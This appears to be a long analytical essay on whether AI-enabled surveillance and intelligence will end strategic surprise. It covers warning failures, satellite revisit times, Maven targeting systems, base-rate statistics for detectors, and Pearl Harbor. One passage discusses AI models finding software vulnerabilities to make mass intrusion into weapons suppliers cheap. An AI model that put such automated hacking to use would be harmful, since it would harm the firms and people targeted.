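# AI-Enabled Intelligence, Strategic Surprise and Crisis Stability

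## Strategic surprise, warning and the claim made for AI

Strategic surprise is an attack or other development that a state does not expect in time to prepare for, and that affects a whole war or the balance of power. Classic cases are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 is a recent one. Intelligence services exist in large part to prevent such surprises. Some analysts and officials now expect AI to make big surprise attacks rare. They reason that an army cannot prepare for a major war without moving people, fuel and ammunition, that satellites and other sensors record much of this movement, and that AI can examine all the recordings, while human analysts can examine only a fraction. This expectation also matters for nuclear weapons, because the sensors that give warning of an attack can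 also be used to find targets for one.

### Kinds of surprise

*Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes Richard Betts's definition, under which strategic surprise occurs when the victim is wrong about whether, when, where or how an attack will come. The definition is broad, so a government that foresees a war and misjudges only the place of attack can still be strategically surprised.

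Tactical surprise is narrower, because the victim expects the war, or is already fighting it, but misjudges when or where an attack will come. An army may know for weeks that an offensive is coming and learn which sector it will hit only when the opening barrage begins. The distinction between tactical and strategic surprise is not always clear. Washington expected war with Japan in late 1941. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) recounts that the US Navy issued a war warning on 27 November, and that its analysts in Hawaii thought Japan would attack British Malaya. Pearl Harbor therefore looks like a tactical surprise if judged only by what was expected, but its consequences make it strategic.

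Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, distinguishes ordinary surprise, which gives the attacker an advantage over an opponent who still fights back, from strategic surprise, which leaves the attacker effectively unopposed for a while. Strategic surprise therefore lets an attacker attempt things that would be hopeless against an alert defender. The roughly 4,000 Hamas raiders of October 2023 aimed to seize the land between Gaza and the West Bank, a goal far beyond their means against an alert Israeli army. Wirtz concludes that surprise appeals most to the weaker side. If he is right, a technology that abolished surprise would not only reduce the victim's losses but also take away the only plan under which some attackers think they can win.

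A technological surprise may not involve an attack. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, apply the term to technological developments that unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain and so require a major response. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence analysts had expected. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked the United States in 1957 because the supposedly backward Soviet Union had done it first, not because anyone had thought it impossible. Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that their test is partly a matter of choice, since a surprise counts as strategic only if policymakers decide it calls for a major response.

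### From collection to response

A warning is a judgement, passed to someone who can act, that a harmful event is likely. It succeeds only if it arrives in time to be useful. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found surprisingly little agreement inside the US intelligence community on how to define warning. Most writers do separate strategic warning, that a serious threat is emerging and needs a response, from tactical warning, which gives the time, target and method of a particular attack. Copple adds an operational stage between them and illustrates all three with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. American and British intelligence services told their governments three months ahead that Russia would attack. Troops then moved towards the border from Russia's central and western military districts. On 19 February, days before the invasion, field hospitals went up near the border.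 A field hospital is an example of an indicator, an observable step that usually precedes an attack.

A warning is useful only if every step in a sequence works. Copple takes a four-step version from the strategist Thomas Mahnken: a service must collect evidence of an enemy action, analysts must interpret it correctly, leaders must decide to act, and they must choose the right action. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, adds a separate stage for getting the warning from analysts to leaders, because so many warnings get lost there. That makes five stages (collection, analysis, warning, decision and response), and there are historical examples of failure at each.

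Collection failed before Pearl Harbor, when the Japanese fleet sailed under radio silence while shore stations sent false traffic, and the American officer tracking the carriers assumed they were still in home waters. Analysis failed in 1973, when Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian troops massing at the Suez Canal and took this for their yearly exercise. Dissemination failed in Hawaii in 1941, where the Army's intelligence staff never received the Navy's war warning because commanders had orders to show it to as few officers as possible. Leaders in Paris and Berlin received American warnings in early 2022 but did not believe them, in part, Ikani writes, because they remembered how wrong American intelligence had been about Iraq. A correct decision can also come too late. Israel's plans in 1973 assumed 48 hours to mobilise the reserves, but the partial call-up went out on the morning of 6 October,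 the day the war began.

Strengthening one link does little for the whole chain. Suppose each of the five links holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. Perfect collection would raise that only to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Real links are not independent, so improving one can strengthen or weaken others. Ikani points out that clear and timely warnings move more easily through a bureaucracy and may find leaders more receptive, so better evidence could strengthen every later link. But analysts who hurry and simplify in order to persuade may lose accuracy.

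Ikani's main complaint is that people sort warnings into successes and failures when most fall somewhere in between. Warning systems are also hard to measure, because a warning that leads the defender to mobilise and the attacker to call off the attack looks afterwards like a false alarm.

### Nuclear forces and the fear of going second

Surprise matters most when a single attack could decide a war. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A missile submarine on patrol is the usual example, because its crew could still fire even if an attacker destroyed every base and silo on land. Such submarines guard against a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, explains why no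 state has yet tried one on an operational arsenal. A single surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage, so an attacker would have to be certain of finding them all.

First-strike stability exists when the forces on both sides give neither much advantage from striking first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a study for the research organisation RAND, assesses it by comparing how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked the enemy's strike. For example, two rivals might each have ten missiles in known silos, with ten warheads on every missile. If two warheads reliably destroy a silo, either side could destroy the other's whole force with two missiles, and whichever side waits may lose everything. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need twenty missiles to destroy ten, but would have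 only ten. Halving both multi-warhead forces would not help, because one missile could then destroy all five of the other side's. This fits the study's finding that the types of forces and the way states base them affect stability more than the totals do.

Crisis stability is first-strike stability together with the perceptions, fears and time pressure that act on leaders. Two states with well-hidden submarines have little to gain by striking first, but a president with only minutes to respond to a false report of incoming missiles during a standoff might launch anyway. Some officials use the term more loosely. Edward Warner, a US representative at the New START arms control talks, has described it as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

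### Who expects what from AI

The most modest version of the optimistic claim concerns only the battlefield. Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024), writing for the French institute Ifri, argue that networks of sensors and data now call into question stealth, concealment and the massing of forces, and with them tactical surprise. They also warn that the new transparency creates illusions of perfect knowledge. The Modern War Institute's *No Place to Hide* goes a little further in its heading "The End of Hidden Movement", though its text describes a change that is only beginning.

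*Extending the Battlespace to Space*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on the war in Ukraine to forecast a battlefield so transparent that strategic surprise becomes harder to achieve. This forecast rests more on satellites and commercial data than on AI itself. AI adds the ability to search the data. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Loss quotes, said that AI lets you "find the needle in the haystack".

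Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report of the American Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, make the fullest case for AI as a warning tool, though a qualified one. In April 2025 they found no system that could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They sorted existing tools by how far ahead they look. Scores of a country's instability look years ahead, forecasts of uncertain outcomes such as elections look weeks or months ahead, and predictions of where troops or violence will appear look days to weeks ahead. The further ahead a tool looks, the less specific its output. They still expect the next generation of systems to give warning a "considerable uplift", chiefly by tracking indicators of conflict with more kinds of data than analysts can handle and by working out, straight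 after a shock, how events might unfold. They use the image of a forest fire, where analysts could follow the tinder and kindling and predict the fire's path without knowing when someone will strike the match.

Balakrishnan and colleagues name two obstacles to predicting war with AI. The first is that wars are rare and poorly recorded, so a model has little to learn from, whereas a weather forecaster can treat even a cyclone as an extension of ordinary storms. The second is that individuals act on impulse or hide their intentions, and people nobody has heard of can set off upheavals, as did the fruit seller whose self-immolation triggered the Arab Spring. They want the American and British services to collect systematic data on tens of thousands of conflicts, then build a range of models whose outputs analysts can compare, and eventually a single simulation of how wars begin. Some of the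 experts they interviewed doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict breaks out. Balakrishnan and colleagues also see a risk if AI does provide early warning, because leaders who hear of a danger very early may conclude that it can wait.

The technology has advanced since that assessment. In February 2026, *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), stated that AI forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. That is encouraging for the optimists, although a war that a government is trying to hide is harder to forecast than events in general.

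Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will reduce how long states can keep secrets, and distinguish two kinds. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. In the extreme case, AI might reconstruct a fair approximation of such a discussion from what is already known about the participants, without a spy or a leak. Technological secrets concern the physical world or mathematics, and a good enough mind can discover them independently. For example, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature.

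If both sorts of secret erode, surprise should become rarer, but the same paper also raises the opposite possibility. Major scientific advances used to need many people, a long time and a lot of money, which gave rivals something to observe. An AI system might make a decisive discovery inside a small datacentre, where outsiders could see almost nothing. Old indicators would then lose their value, and states might face more surprises like that of 1949 even as surprise invasions became harder. Pruet and colleagues present this as an open question rather than a forecast. Like Balakrishnan and colleagues, they rely heavily on interviews and existing research, so neither work tests AI warning in practice.

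### Five premises

Together, these positions amount to a stronger claim than most of their holders make. Preparing a large attack takes months and leaves traces in railway yards, fuel depots, hospitals and factories. AI compares all these traces with normal activity every day and detects the changes. The defender learns of the attack early enough to mobilise, call on allies and publish the evidence. A potential attacker who knows this has no hope of surprise and is less likely to attack. Rivals who no longer fear a surprise attack can be patient with each other.

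The argument depends on five premises:

1. AI reveals an adversary's forces and industry: where the units are, what the factories produce, and how both are changing.
2. Visible preparations reveal intentions, so that analysts can tell an attack from an exercise or a bluff.
3. Leaders act on the warning, soon enough and on a large enough scale.
4. The opponent cannot restore concealment, whether by hiding better or by feeding false information to the sensors and the software.
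5. Fewer surprises mean safer crises.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A state might have an exact daily count of the tanks across its border and still not know whether the neighbouring government has decided on war, or will decide tomorrow. Even if it knows, its leaders might hesitate for fear of provoking the attack or wrecking the economy with a mobilisation. Its system might work well for two years, until the opponent learns what it detects. Even perfect collection doesn't help if the decisive preparations happen on a server.

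The premise about safer crises differs from the others because it could be false even if surprise attacks became rare. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* gives the hopeful view that satellites can prevent escalation by easing fears of an impending attack. Pruet and colleagues accept that poor awareness can increase such fears and encourage pre-emption, but they add that better awareness can also embolden a state by convincing it that it would win, and that among nuclear powers it may include awareness of the other side's missiles.

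## What AI adds to finding forces and measuring industry

The first premise is that AI, given enough images and signals, can locate an opponent's units and determine what its factories produce. This is already largely true for ordinary military equipment in the open, although cheap satellites have contributed at least as much as AI. The premise is weaker for rare objects, and weaker still for activity inside buildings.

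### From an image to a report

A sensor can detect tanks in a railway yard only if it passes over while they are there. The time between passes is called the revisit time. If satellites pass over the yard six times a day, the average revisit time is four hours. A convoy driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 160 kilometres in that time, so analysts who find the yard empty on the next pass have to search an area of about 80,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Austria. With five times as many passes, or thirty a day, the average revisit time falls to 48 minutes and the search area shrinks by a factor of 25, to about 3,200 square kilometres.

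Software then has to pick out the tanks. In object detection, a model trained on labelled images marks each object it finds and scores how closely it resembles a tank, a truck or a launcher. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) explains that a system typically acts once a score crosses a threshold. A low threshold catches nearly every tank but also mistakes many tractors for tanks, and raising it removes those errors but misses some tanks. Change detection compares a new image with older ones of the same place and flags differences, such as new tents or a longer line of railway wagons. It is often more useful for warning, because analysts already expect tanks at a garrison and want to know whether they have left.

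Sensor fusion combines different kinds of data into one estimate of what is where. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the military and government, is developing models that take in photographs, radar images, infrared data, written reports and records of radio signals, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Radar can see through cloud and darkness when an ordinary camera can't, and a radio signal may reveal which brigade a group of trucks belongs to. Tracking then joins successive detections into the path of a single object. This is fairly easy for a ship on the open sea but very hard for one of forty identical trucks on a motorway.

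Finally, the NGA has also partly automated writing and sending reports. Some of its reports now carry the label "100 percent machine-generated". According to Breaking Defense, Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said these reports circulate at the highest levels of the US government.

### What the satellites add

Much of the new transparency comes from more and better cameras in orbit. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare two generations of commercial satellite. The French SPOT satellites, launched between 1986 and 1993, weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million each to build and took images in which each pixel covered ten metres of ground. A SkySat, which the American company Planet operates, weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has half-metre pixels. The hull of a Russian T-72 tank, about seven metres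 long and three and a half wide, would fill about a quarter of one pixel in a SPOT image and about a hundred pixels in a SkySat image, enough for a person or a program to tell it from a bus.

Two SPOT satellites could photograph a given target once a day. Planet's 21 SkySats average six visits a day, and the company plans to increase that to thirty, with sharper images. Planet also runs more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites called Doves, which photograph the whole Earth daily, but with four-metre pixels, so a tank fills only a pixel or two. For now, analysts can therefore get sharp images several times a day for only a limited number of places, and have coarse daily images of the rest.

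Launch costs fell even faster than building costs. Fetter and Sankaran put the price of carrying a kilogram to low orbit at about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The world launched about 100 satellites a year in the 2000s and more than 2,800 in 2023, although many of those are communications satellites without cameras. Both the United States and China now have a better view from orbit. China launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to use them for military surveillance and targeting.

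American government satellites have followed the same path. The National Reconnaissance Office (2026), which builds and runs the country's spy satellites, has launched more than 200 in the past few years. Many belong to a new constellation of smaller satellites, which made over 400,000 collections in 2025. Data from this constellation now reaches users in less than ten minutes instead of hours, and should eventually reach them in seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. In exchange for this speed, the office accepts less detail than its large satellites deliver. Some of its satellites also support a mission to detect moving vehicles from orbit, which matters most for mobile nuclear missiles.

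These numbers are large but do not amount to constant monitoring. Four hundred thousand collections a year is about 1,100 a day for the whole world. According to SpaceNews, Brett Markham, the NGA's deputy director, said in May 2026 that some people believe his agency can already know everything about everywhere at all times, and added, "I wish that were true."

### What the software adds

People alone could not use all that these satellites collect, and without AI most of the new images would go unseen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the chief technology officer of Maxar, another commercial satellite company, said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Taken literally, his figure means that keeping up with that one company would require about 31,000 analysts working every day, and the NGA has some 15,000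 specialists in all. The agency's director, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress that the data it takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. In the National Reconnaissance Office's *NRO calls on industry to innovate with focus on scaling* (2026), Bill Adkins, the office's second-ranking official, described the task as finding "more needles in bigger haystacks" without enough people to search them.

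AI also affects what the satellites collect. If a coarse daily image shows a new clearing in a forest near a border, software can flag it and direct a sharper satellite to look on the next pass. A human planner might not have noticed the clearing for weeks. The National Reconnaissance Office's *AI revolutionizing NRO’s delivery of space-based capabilities critical to national security* (2026) describes work on both image recognition on board the satellite and AI that helps assign tasks across the constellation. Good scheduling shortens the revisit time for important places without the cost of another launch.

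The best-known deployed systems share the name Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with drone video. NGA Maven, the geospatial agency's part of the programme, detects objects in imagery and had over 30,000 active users in March 2026, according to congressional testimony by Markham (2026). The Maven Smart System, a separate and broader platform built by the software company Palantir, shows those detections on one map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. A user can click on a detected vehicle, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. NATO has its own version, which reached full technical operational capability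 in June 2026.

Officials credit these systems with large gains in speed. Military commands told the NGA that its Maven had cut the time needed to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% in some cases, according to Markham, and automated tools now do about 30% of basic analytic work at the agency's regional data centres. Analysts got through 40% more imagery in a year using computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Smart System to match the performance of the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, so they did not test the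 system against an enemy trying hard to hide.

The Smart System has since had a larger trial in war. In the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS considers possible before the system existed. Harper quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as putting the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures show how quickly staff can turn a detection into an attack, but not how many Iranian launchers the software missed. Many of the targets were presumably fixed sites that planners had listed years earlier. For a defender who wants warning of an attack, the share of the hidden force it has found matters more than the number of strikes per day.

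Accuracy figures are scarcer and less flattering. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into its first combat trial in 2017, Maven's algorithm correctly identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video about 80% of the time. In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for the 18th Airborne's human analysts, and it did worse outside the desert landscapes that dominated its training images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now describes models that meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That is plausible, given how fast image recognition has improved, but performance still depends on the training images. A model learns to recognise launchers from pictures of them, and states let outsiders photograph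 very few of their newest ones. Grossman and Goldman call the lack of large amounts of good data a fundamental limitation in warfare. Computing power is another limitation, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it wants Congress to pay for its own.

The largest gain may come from combining data rather than recognising objects. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data from separate systems and 3% analysing it. By 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into the Smart System. Much of this is database engineering that a patient organisation could have done without AI, but it addresses a real weakness. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said that recent intelligence failures in supporting Ukraine were "almost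 never collection failures" but failures to integrate what allies had collected, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, are the newest addition. An anonymous NGA official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, said that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. Finding patterns across time is the capability in these systems closest to what strategic warning requires. For example, an analyst could ask which Russian fuel depots have filled up faster than in any previous spring and get an answer in minutes.

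A language model's mistakes could be hard to spot because, as Grossman and Goldman point out, its incorrect responses read as fluently as its correct ones. SpaceNews reported that algorithms are also more limited than human analysts in interpreting context. A model asked about fuel depots might correctly describe the extra fuel but miss that nearby farms were about to start spring ploughing. A warning system looks at the same places day after day, so if the model's answer changed with the angle of the sun, the system would register the change as movement on the ground. Chris Scolese, the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, said his organisation needs to be able to verify a model's outputs and understand how the model reached them.

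### Rare objects among common ones

Whether a detector is accurate enough depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among the objects searched. Suppose a region contains 1,000,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector that finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 95 launchers and about 10,000 lorries, buses and farm machines. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is a launcher, even though the detector is right about 99% of the objects it examines.

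In general, the share of flags that are correct is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *s* is the share of real launchers that the detector finds, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *b* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising *s* from 95% to a perfect 100% adds five launchers and leaves all 10,000 false flags in place. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01% removes 99% of the false flags, and about half of those that remain are then real.

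Other methods can reach the same result. A second sensor with the same error rates could check every object, and the system would flag only those that both sensors pick out. Or analysts could use what they know about where launchers operate and search only the 10,000 objects near the bases. The table gives the outcome in each case.

| Search | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are launchers |
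|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 objects, 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 objects, 0.01% false-alarm rate | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000,000 objects, two independent sensors at 1% each | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 objects near known bases, 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 99 | 49% |

A second sensor or good background knowledge can therefore help as much as a detector with a hundred times fewer false alarms. This is the statistical case for sensor fusion and for keeping analysts who know the country. But a second sensor helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A timber lorry carrying long logs might fool both a camera and a radar, as a good decoy would. Searching near the bases works only while the launchers stay there, and an opponent who expects an attack will send them elsewhere.

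An army is much easier to detect. Suppose the same region holds no launchers, but 20,000 military trucks arrive before an invasion. With no army present, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the region's million objects produces about 10,000 flags a day. If 20,000 of those objects are now army trucks, it produces nearly 29,000. Analysts can see that something has changed without knowing which flags are correct. The first premise therefore holds best for the kind of attack the optimists have in mind, a large invasion by land, and much less well for a small force or a few hidden weapons.

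The previous section gives detection times, user numbers and the share of objects correctly identified, but no false-alarm rate, *f*. Without it, an outsider cannot calculate how far to trust a single Maven detection of something rare. Markham told Congress that NGA Maven produces millions of detections. If one in a thousand is wrong, there are still thousands of errors, and they make up a larger share of the results for rarer objects.

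### Factories, shipyards and silos

A long war depends on production, so the premise also covers industry. AI does help here, because industrial activity has side effects that software can measure. The number of cars in a factory's car park indicates how many people work there, and if the car park starts to fill at night, the plant has probably added a shift. Thermal images show which furnaces are hot. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* mentions that governments can buy data on the health of shipyards derived from sound recordings. The NGA buys this kind of analysis from companies through a programme called Luno, whose contracts cover economic monitoring. Defense Daily reported that 85% to 90% of the Luno contracts awarded so far use some form of AI.

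Shipyards are unusually easy to monitor by satellite. A large warship spends months or years in a dock or on a slipway, often outdoors, so a satellite that misses it one week can photograph it the next. Analysts can count and measure the hulls, but the weapons, sensors and reactor inside are much harder to assess, as is the quality of the welding.

In two Cold War cases, better collection corrected a bad estimate of industry. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence feared a "bomber gap". At an air show in 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again, which led foreign observers to overcount them. American estimates then projected a Soviet force of several hundred heavy bombers by around 1960, based partly on what Soviet aircraft plants seemed able to build. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956, and the photographs showed far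 too few bombers to support that projection. The Soviet Union eventually fielded only a fraction of the projected force.

A "missile gap" scare followed in the late 1950s, when some American estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. That August, the first successful Corona photographic satellite returned its film to Earth. By September 1961, American intelligence had reduced its estimate of Soviet intercontinental launchers to between 10 and 25. The early Soviet missile was huge and needed a large launch site with a railway line, so a fairly crude camera was enough to settle how many launchers there were.

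In both cases the Americans had wrongly estimated Soviet output from Soviet capacity. The Soviet Union could have built hundreds of bombers, but chose not to. Photographs corrected the error only once interpreters could count finished bombers and launch pads, or see that the expected ones were missing. The interpreters did this by eye with a magnifying glass, which suggests that AI is not essential where the objects are large, few and outdoors.

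China's missile silos show both the value and the limits of abundant imagery. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute used commercial satellite images to identify about 120 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen. Within weeks Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, and a third turned up in Inner Mongolia, bringing the total to about 300 silos. The builders had covered the excavations with inflatable domes, but the domes stood about three kilometres apart in a grid, which made the site more conspicuous from above. Work at Yumen had begun in 2020, so images of it had been accumulating for about a year before these researchers looked in the right place. A program that compared images of the whole desert month by month would probably have flagged the site much sooner. American military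 intelligence may well have known already, since US Strategic Command responded to the second discovery by suggesting that the public was only now learning what the command had been saying all along.

The images showed that China was building silos, but not how many would hold missiles. Some analysts thought China might move a small number of missiles among many silos, as the United States had once considered doing, while others expected it to fill them all. In its report on the Chinese military at the end of 2025, the US Defense Department estimated that China had loaded more than 100. That leaves about two-thirds of the silos either empty or uncertain more than four years after images of them became available online.

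### Output, quality and research

Construction is easier to see than production because it is slower, larger and outdoors. Suppose satellites measure the assembly hall of a missile plant to within 5%. A hall of that size might produce 100 to 200 missiles a year on one shift, and the plant might run one shift or three, so annual output could be anywhere from 100 to 600. Sharper images would measure the floor area more precisely, but most of the uncertainty comes from the output per shift and the number of shifts. Night-time traffic might show how many shifts the plant runs, but not that it is waiting for a batch of rocket fuel or that a third of its guidance units fail inspection.

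Even a government with every right to the information has trouble tracing a supply chain. Stanley, the Pentagon official who praised Maven's 13,000 targets, said in the same discussion that his department was not good at connecting its logistics data back to early suppliers. Working out another country's supply chain from satellite data is unlikely to be easier.

How well observers can count a stockpile depends on how the state stores it. Since 2022, volunteers have used commercial images to count the Soviet-era tanks in Russia's storage yards, and have watched the rows thin out as the war in Ukraine went on. The tanks were visible because they stood outside, but the volunteers could not tell from above which ones had working engines. Shells and missiles usually sit in bunkers, where observers can at best count the wagons going in and out.

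Quality is even harder to measure. In January 2024, Bloomberg reported an American intelligence assessment that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and some silos in western China with lids that did not work properly. In overhead imagery, a silo with a faulty lid looks the same as one that works. Intelligence about such defects has to come from human sources, intercepted messages or stolen files.

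AI may make it easier to steal production schedules, inspection results and research notes, which all exist on computers, because models can now find the kind of flaw that lets an intruder in. In the spring of 2026 Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found critical security vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed for years, and smaller specialised models were able to find some of the same ones, according to Grossman and Goldman. Finding a flaw is only part of a break-in, but automation could make the whole attempt cheap. If each attempt cost $200, a spy agency could target 10,000 firms in a missile programme's supply chain for $2 million, where human hackers would have had to choose a few. A weapons plant may have defenders with AI of their own, and may keep its most important machines off any outside network. Small suppliers are less likely to have these protections, and a spy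 agency could learn a good deal about the plant's output from their order books. Of the developments described here, this one could do the most to show what happens inside buildings, though nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much it has yielded.

Research has always been the hardest activity to observe, so analysts have often had to infer it from the people involved. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. If AI does more of the research, fewer scientists would have to stop publishing, which would make a secret program harder to detect this way.

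A data centre is easy to find because it needs a large building, cooling equipment and a heavy connection to the power grid. Its electricity supply also limits how much computing it can do. A site drawing 100 megawatts, at an assumed 1.4 kilowatts for each AI chip and its share of the cooling, could run about 70,000 chips. This estimate does not show what the chips are used for, since they could answer customers' questions one week and design a torpedo the next while giving off the same heat. An observer who counts every data centre in a country learns roughly how much research AI could do there but has to guess what it is actually doing, much as analysts in 1955 knew something about Soviet aircraft plants but had to guess how many bombers they were building.

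Wrong guesses would matter more as research sped up. Pruet and colleagues, in the OpenAI paper discussed earlier, imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. One side could then make a century's progress in a decade, and by 2040 have methods that its rivals' planners did not expect until about 2130. This is an illustration, not a forecast. But a rival that counted buildings and scientists would have little chance of telling a laboratory working at the new speed from one working at the old.

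Most inventions have to be built and tested before they matter in war, which gives observers another chance to detect them. A new missile needs flight tests, which radars and satellites can detect. A new submarine needs a shipyard, and making any weapon in quantity involves factories, lorries and night shifts. The exceptions are advances that consist only of software or mathematics, such as a way to break a rival's codes or a better method of picking out a submarine's noise in recordings from microphones already on the seabed. These would need no new hardware that a satellite could photograph.

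## Why states have been surprised when the evidence was in hand

The United States had a great deal of accurate information about Japan before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, as did Israel about Egypt and Syria before they attacked in 1973. Scholars have built much of the theory of warning failure on these two cases, but they disagree about what went wrong. More data or faster sorting would remove only some of the causes they propose.

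### Pearl Harbor

From 1940, American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher. Only a few senior officials saw the decrypts, codenamed MAGIC. In late September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The Americans translated the message by mid-October, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and most of those who read it took it for ordinary spying.

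On 27 November, the day of the Navy's war warning, General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, received a separate warning that hostile action was possible at any moment. He prepared for sabotage by local residents and parked his aircraft close together so that fewer men could guard them. When he reported to Washington that he had taken steps against sabotage, nobody there told him that he was preparing for the wrong danger.

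On the morning of 7 December, MAGIC showed that Japan's envoys had orders to deliver a final message at 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote a new warning shortly before noon. The army could not get through to Honolulu by radio, so it sent the warning by commercial telegraph, and Short's headquarters received it after the attack. A telephone call might have given Hawaii a little over an hour's warning, enough to man the guns and get some fighters into the air. At about 7 a.m., nearly an hour before the first bombs fell, two radar operators on Oahu detected a large formation of aircraft more than 130 miles away. The duty officer was expecting American bombers from California and told the operators not to worry.

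### Signals and noise

The standard account of these events is Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked at RAND, used "signal" for evidence that pointed to the enemy's real plan and "noise" for anything irrelevant or misleading. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* gives the core of her argument. The United States had never before had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy", but no person or agency held all the signals at once. Reports about Japan competed for attention with a mass of reports about the war in Europe. The few people who saw MAGIC saw it too briefly to study it, and each assumed that the others would interpret it the same way.

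Modern software would have helped with much of this. A searchable database could have put the Honolulu message beside every other Japanese question about Pearl Harbor, and an analyst could have seen that Tokyo wanted unusual detail about that port. But Wohlstetter also argued that people can easily separate signals from noise only after the event. Before the attack, a program could have ranked the Honolulu message highly only if someone had set it to look for an attack on Hawaii, or if it flagged every odd request, including many that led nowhere. Analysts were also limited in what they could have found early on, because Japan did not make its final decision to attack until the last minute.

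Wohlstetter wrote that the advantage had shifted towards the surprise attacker since 1941, despite advances in machine decoding and translation, because a successful first strike had become so much more valuable. The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, thought her too pessimistic, since the United States had built a proper system of analysis and unified estimates after the war. About ten years after his review, that system misjudged whether Egypt and Syria would attack Israel.

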